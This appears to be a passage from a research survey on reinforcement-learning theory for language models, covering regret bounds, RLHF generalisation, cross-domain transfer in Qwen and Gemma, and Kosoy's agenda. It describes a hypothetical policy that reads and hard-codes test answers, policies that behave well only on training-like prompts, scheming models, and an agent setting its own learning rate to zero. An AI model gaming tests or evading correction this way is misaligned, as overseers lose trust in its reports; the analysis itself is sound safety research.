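The size of $\alpha$ depends on whether partly correct work helps. If each wrong step leaves an 80% chance of recovering, $\alpha$ is at least 0.25 for a chain of any length. Partly correct work does not help in parity, where the model starts from random choices and has to discover which of $d$ numbers to multiply. A wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, and a correct choice about one number helps only if the choices about all the others are correct too. The advantage is then $\alpha = 1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in 524,000 for 20 numbers.

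The theorem's count includes updates but not resampling. In the example with an 80% chance of recovery, suppose the model starts by picking the correct skill half the time. It then passes each step with probability 0.9 and a chain of 100 steps with probability 0.000027, so it needs about 38,000 samples for each response it can train on. The number of updates grows with the square of the chain's length, while the number of samples needed per update at the start of training grows exponentially with the length.

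The base model can also determine which method training converges to. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice always passes, while writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt was 1. Let $p$ be the probability of writing 1 at each step. After a first 1, the response passes with probability $p$; after a first 2, with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio is

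$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above one third. Starting above that value, training converges to a success rate of 100%. Starting below it, training makes the wrong method more and more common and stops at 50%.

Missing samples do not cause the failure here, because every response has positive probability and the gradient is exact in the limit of large batches. The failure is also consistent with the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, which covers tabular policies. A tabular policy would have separate parameters for each prompt and each first digit, while this model uses the same parameters for all of them. A language model shares its weights far more widely, so the theorem does not rule out this kind of failure there.

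Barzilai and colleagues confirmed the one-third threshold and the effect of chain length in simulations of their own model. They have not measured the task-advantage ratio in a real language model. In principle, a developer could estimate the ratio at a given step by sampling many completions from each of several alternatives, similar to how VinePPO estimates the value of an unfinished solution.

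## From reward on training prompts to behaviour elsewhere

If every assumption of the classical theorems held for a language model and training ended with zero regret, no policy would earn more reward on the training problems than the trained one. But many policies can earn that maximum, and the theorems don't determine which of them training produces.

### Two policies with zero regret

Cheng and colleagues scored each solution to a coding problem by the fraction of ten tests it passed. We can compare two policies in a similar, hypothetical setup where the model can read the tests.

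- The solver writes programs that work for every valid input.
- The exploiter writes programs that recognise the ten test inputs and return stored answers.

The solver and the exploiter both always get a reward of 1, the maximum. Their shortfall $V^* - V^\pi$ is zero in every episode, so neither makes a PAC-MDP mistake or has any regret. When a user supplies an eleventh input, only the solver's program works.

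The theorem still holds here, because one of its premises is that policies are evaluated in the environment used for learning, and there the two policies are equally good. Hiding the tests, or drawing new inputs for every attempt, would lower the exploiting policy's reward. But other pairs of policies could still earn equal reward, such as one that always solves the problem and one that solves it only when the prompt looks like a training prompt.

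The base model and the training method determine which policy results. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The solver's programs and the exploiter's earn the same reward, so their ratio doesn't change. If the base model writes a working program 2% of the time and a test-exploiting one 0.5% of the time, a well-trained model with a weak penalty will still exploit the tests in about one response out of five. In the theoretical model of Cheng and colleagues, training without a penalty favours whichever successful method was most common at the start. The exploit would die out in this example, and the working programs would die out if the starting proportions were reversed.

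Cheng and colleagues documented a milder real case in 2026. They rewarded Qwen3-14B-Base only for correct final answers in mathematics, then tested its tool use. One prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, with sources. The base model made a single correct tool call. The trained model began with the same call, then asked for the tool's output, simulated more of the interaction and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. The maths reward never depended on whether the model stopped after a tool call. This was not an exploit. One example can't show how common the fault is, but the model's score on the whole tool-use test fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

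### New prompts of the same kind

The smallest change is from the training prompts to new prompts from the same distribution. Even here, a guarantee about reward may not distinguish the two policies, because if new coding problems also come with readable tests, the exploiter earns as much reward on them as it did in training.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds a more useful quantity for training from human feedback. It distinguishes the learned reward $\hat r$ from a target reward $r^*$, which represents what people want. Both lie between 0 and 1. The developer samples $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, then averages the learned reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The developer clips each response's log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to $[-\tau, \tau]$ to limit the effect of extreme values.

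Let $\hat J$ be this measured average, and let $J^*$ be the true average of the target reward minus the exact penalty. For a policy fixed before the prompts are drawn, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J - J^*| \le (1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + C\sqrt{L} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)$$

The three terms are the sampling error, the reward shift error and the KL clipping error.

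The sampling-error term is about 0.033 with 10,000 prompts, 16 responses to each, $\beta=0.04$, $\tau=10$ and $\delta=0.05$. More responses per prompt reduce only the $1/\sqrt{K}$ part. So for a fixed total number of responses, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt, unless processing a new prompt takes more compute than generating another response.

**Reward shift error.** $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training data, and $C$ measures how far the policy has moved from that data. $C^2$ is the average, over the policy's responses, of how many times more common each response is under the policy than in the data.

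Suppose one response in 10,000 in the reward model's data exploits the tests, and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0 but is otherwise perfect. Then $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.01. If the trained policy always exploits the tests, those responses have become 10,000 times more common, so $C$ is 100 and the term equals 1. This is exactly the true error, because the learned reward is 1 and the target reward is 0. So a reward model with a tiny average error can still lead to a policy that is always wrong.

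The same factor makes the bound vacuous for policies that have moved far from the one that supplied the reward model's data. If the prompts come from the same distribution, $C$ is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the new policy's divergence from that earlier one over a whole response. With a typical reward error of 0.1, the term exceeds 1 once $D_{\text{KL}}$ passes 4.6, an average of 0.0046 per token for a 1,000-token response. Developers also can't compute the term directly, because preference comparisons do not normally reveal $L$, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

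Clipping changes the objective, so the KL clipping error remains even with unlimited samples. If 5% of responses have a log-ratio of 30, clipping at $\tau = 10$ adds $0.04 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 0.04$. A higher $\tau$ reduces this term but increases the sampling error. For the sample sizes above, the bound is lowest when clipping affects about 3.7% of responses.

For a policy chosen using the same prompts, Tang and colleagues add a complexity term to the sampling error, replacing $\log(4/\delta)$ with $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)+\log(8/\delta)$. Here $Q$ is the distribution of weights after training and $P$ is a distribution fixed in advance. Choosing the best of 20 existing checkpoints adds only $\log 20$, which raises the sampling error in the example from 0.033 to 0.045. Extending the bound to the training itself is much harder. With 48,000 problems, 16 responses to each and no KL penalty, the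 sampling term is below 1 only if $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is under about 61,000, or one unit for every 230,000 weights in a 14-billion-weight model.

### Opposite effects in other domains

Tang and colleagues' bound allows the prompts to change, but $C$ becomes infinite if the new prompts include any that the reward model's data could never contain. Questions from another domain can easily fall into this category, so how the model behaves on them is mostly an empirical question.

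Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems and tested both models before and after.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
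| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0% → 66.3% | 77.1% → 75.9% |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, scores rose in one model and fell in the other. A few of these changes were half a point or less, and Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions while Qwen had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family. It does show that success in the training domain is a poor predictor of performance in other domains. Scores on both safety tests, which measure whether the model refuses the right requests, worsened in all three reinforcement learning runs, although the rewards concerned only mathematics and code.

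Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model did more damage, lowering Gemma's scores on all 14 tests and Qwen's on ten. But the fine-tuning used a learning rate fifty times higher, so the training method may not be the only cause.

Comparing Pass@1 with Pass@1024 gives another view of what training changed.

| Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
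| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The AIME results are weak evidence, because each change is only two problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, the base model had solved one of the two lost problems in three of 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. The gain on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection, is much larger. Adding coding problems to the training raised Qwen's Pass@1024 on BoxNet to 67.0%, even though the task belongs to neither training domain.

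Training that included coding problems could also make a model lose a programming skill. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. At least one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 74.

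### Why a strategy spreads or disappears

Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to changes in which strategies the model chooses. They used a language model to classify the methods in Qwen's responses before and after mathematics training, with 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

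That figure doesn't show that training produced new methods, because a method the base model uses in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

Their theory splits a response into two stages. The model first picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed library and then writes an answer $y$ using it:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Each prompt $x$ has a list of features $\phi(x)$ that training does not change. The overlap between a new prompt $x'$ and a training prompt $x_i$ is

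$$c_i = \frac{\langle \phi(x'), \phi(x_i)\rangle}{\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}$$

Let $\pi_0$ be the base model and $\pi_t$ the model at time $t$. The transfer theorem states that

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right)^{c_i}$$

If training makes a strategy four times as probable on one problem, and the overlap is 0.5, training on that problem doubles the strategy's weight on the new prompt. A negative overlap would reduce that weight.

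As training continues with an extremely weak KL penalty, only the strategies with the greatest total support remain on the new prompt. A strategy's total support is the sum of the new prompt's overlaps with the training problems on which that strategy works. The remaining strategies keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model.

For example, suppose the base model handles a new problem by listing cases 50% of the time, by algebra 40% and by computer search 10%, and that it carries out the right strategy perfectly. If the training problems support algebra and search equally and listing cases less, the trained model uses algebra 80% of the time and search 20%. Success doubles from 40% to 80% if the problem needs algebra, but falls from 50% to zero if it can only be solved by listing cases.

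The same account applies to a model that exploits tests. Exploiting the tests works on every training problem where the model can read them, so the model can keep doing it alongside honest programming. On a new problem without readable tests, it would still try the exploit as often as it did in training, and those attempts would fail.

Cheng and colleagues also derive conditions under which Pass@N rises or falls. These depend on how many problems have a success rate near or below $1/N$. Suppose training removes every working strategy on 10% of problems, and the base model's success rate was below 0.36% on at most 2.5% of problems. By their theorem, Pass@1024 then falls by more than five points. Pass@N rises instead if training makes rare working strategies common enough, even though it adds no new strategies to the library.

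The theory shows how one mechanism could produce both the gains and the losses, but it did not predict them. Nobody has measured the overlaps for Qwen or Gemma, and the theorem could fit either result if the overlaps are chosen freely. Its proof also requires the training prompts to have independent features, so 48,000 problems need at least 48,000 features. The features of a real language model also change during training.

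### Forecasting scores from the early part of a run

Without the overlaps, a developer can still extrapolate from scores measured earlier in training. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to test scores up to step 200, then continued both Qwen runs to step 350, nearly twice the computation. With $R_0$ the base model's score and $C$ the computation so far, the curves are

$$R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_0 + b\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

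The S-shaped curve on the left levels off at $A$, while the logarithmic curve on the right keeps rising. They are hard to tell apart over the range used for fitting. For AIME 2024 in the run with mathematics and code, with computation measured in steps, the fitted S-shaped curve gives about 45% at step 200 and 46% at step 350, while the logarithmic curve gives 47% and 55%.

The scores levelled off in that run, as the S-curve predicted, but stayed closer to the logarithmic curve in the run with mathematics alone. Forecasts were good for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning. Some fits were too loose to interpret. For example, when the mathematics run was tested on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the fitted S-curve had its halfway point at about 20,000 steps and a final score of 100%.

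Cheng and colleagues prove that their strategy model approximately produces both shapes over a short stretch of training. The proof covers a single training prompt and assumes that training on it helps on every test prompt, so it doesn't explain the cases where training lowered scores. A forecast also covers only the tests a developer thought to run, and the exploiter's score on readable tests would follow a smooth curve.

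### Aims that coincide during training

A larger problem arises when two aims lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Suppose the charging point is always in the far corner of the robot's grid. A policy that heads for the charging point and one that heads for the far corner are both optimal, and they behave identically during training. If someone then moves the charging point, the second policy still takes the robot competently to the corner.

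A low score in a new domain may only mean that a model has become less capable, but the robot that walks to the corner has lost no ability. A capable language model with the wrong aim could do far more harm than one that simply fails. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives several circumstances in which a model that does well on its training loss could act unsafely, including unusual inputs, hostile prompts and failures of human oversight. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues that no reward function fixed in advance can deal with all such changes, and proposes studying how an agent can detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation.

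Researchers need a theory of *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, to predict which policy training will produce. The dispute about "scheming" models, which behave well in training because doing so serves some other aim, shows why. One argument for expecting such models is that a huge variety of aims would give a model a reason to earn high reward, but only a few of those aims are intended, so training would be more likely to find a schemer.

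Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, draws on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to reject this counting argument. The same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn addition. Two four-digit numbers have nearly 20,000 possible sums, so almost none of the functions that match the training examples give the right sum for more than half of the remaining pairs. Yet trained networks do generalise to pairs they have not seen. A sound version of the argument would have to compare how much of the space of possible weights leads to each kind of model, and nobody knows how to do that.

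As Turner says, this removes one reason to expect schemers but gives no reason to rule them out. His essay also doesn't cover training designed to make a model act autonomously. When a commenter described long training on outcomes in varied environments, Turner agreed that such training could be a very bad idea.

### Do convergence theorems reach the cases that matter?

Turner has also argued that we can learn little about a trained model's aims from convergence theorems. These theorems typically require the agent to visit every state repeatedly while the learning rate follows a suitable schedule. A robot that tried every action in every real-world situation would soon destroy itself. A language model trained to help with research will never try every sequence of tokens even once, and finite-time guarantees take effect far too late. An agent able to change its own training could also set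 its learning rate to zero. Turner doubts that a cleverer proof could overcome these obstacles.

He prefers to describe reward as controlling the size of each update, which matches the role of $R-b$ in the policy gradient. On this view, when a policy reliably reaches some place A, we should ask how the network manages to get there, rather than infer that it wants reward or would look for reward elsewhere.

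Another researcher replied that the theorems remain a useful abstraction, because nobody would use reinforcement learning if they did not hold reasonably well in practice. Someone who puts reward at A to get an agent that goes towards A usually succeeds, even when the exact conditions for convergence are not met. The researcher therefore didn't find it particularly misleading to say that the agent maximises reward. Another participant added that practical methods such as PPO were developed from simpler algorithms that do have guarantees.

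Turner's objection about visiting every state is too broad for the newer theory. The bound for XPO depends on the number of features, not on the number of possible texts, and other bounds depend on the base model's coverage. The idea that an agent could change its learning rate applies to hypothetical agents, since a model that only writes answers to maths problems cannot access its training settings.

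But his main point would still hold even if someone proved a much better theorem. The reply is about whether training produces a policy that goes to A. Both robots on the grid go to A, so we can't tell from the practical success of reinforcement learning which of them we have.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes to strengthen the guarantees by developing a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The aim is to prove that a particular design is safe under stated assumptions, as cryptographers do for their protocols. Researchers would then have to check the assumptions rather than trust a long chain of informal steps. Kosoy also argues that we can't learn from experiments alone how far their results extend to new systems.

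Regret bounds are central to the programme, which aims to choose an objective on which good performance implies safety, then prove that an algorithm performs well on it. Kosoy gives several reasons why the classical bounds are not enough for this.

Some environments contain *traps*, which are mistakes that an agent can never undo. Suppose an agent can choose only once between actions A and B. In one possible world, A leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and B leads to 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whatever the agent does, its expected regret in at least one of these worlds is at least half the number of steps. Learning can't help, because the agent finds out which world it is in only after choosing.

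Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* deals with traps by letting the agent hand decisions to a human. Steven Byrnes explains the method in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. The human must avoid traps and at least sometimes choose the best action. The agent learns from these choices and delegates less over time. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this method without assuming that episodes restart or that traps are absent.

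A later proposal allows for a human who sometimes makes fatal mistakes. The agent samples several courses of action from its prediction of what the human would do and takes the best. If each has at most a 1% chance of leading to a trap, the best of five has at most a 5% chance. The agent acts only when the expected benefit outweighs this extra risk. An agent that searched freely for the highest score would have no such limit on its risk.

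Learning theory also usually assumes realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is an exact model of the world. This can't hold when the world includes the agent's own computer. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which represents each hypothesis by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so that a hypothesis can predict some things and leave others open. In a master's thesis, Kosoy analysed regret for bandits with hypotheses of this kind, which is still a much simpler setting than a language model's.

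Researchers in the programme also question the assumption that an agent observes its reward. People care about many things they don't directly see, such as how many people have malaria. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* derives a regret bound for an agent that can only estimate its reward, through experiments that may lower that reward. The same problem arises in the coding example, where the developer cares whether the program works and the tests are only one way to find out.

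A guarantee of this kind could distinguish the solver from the exploiter. If the objective is working code and regret keeps accumulating while people use the system, the exploiter's regret grows with every failed program. The same applies to the robot that walks to an empty corner. The classical theorem can't distinguish the systems in each pair because its measure of regret covers only training, or depends only on passed tests.

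Byrnes doubts that researchers can prove such bounds for powerful systems without first solving the problem of unintended aims. Kosoy's theory mostly describes agents that update probabilities over a list of hypotheses, and this updating has no aims of its own. Byrnes expects that a system able to invent new concepts would have to search for useful thoughts in a goal-directed way, and that this search could acquire unintended aims. A proof of low regret would then have to show why the search does not acquire them. He also finds it suspicious that a general performance bound with no reference to shutdown could settle whether an AI lets people switch it off.

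In a reply to Byrnes's essay, someone who appears to be Kosoy argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the long run, relative to some natural prior over environments. Deep reinforcement learning should satisfy such a bound too, but nobody yet knows the right prior or the rate of convergence. Finding that prior would supply much of the theory of inductive bias that Turner says is missing, because it would describe the environments in which these networks learn well. Traps would still be a problem, because an algorithm whose regret bound assumes there are no traps can make an irreversible mistake early on.
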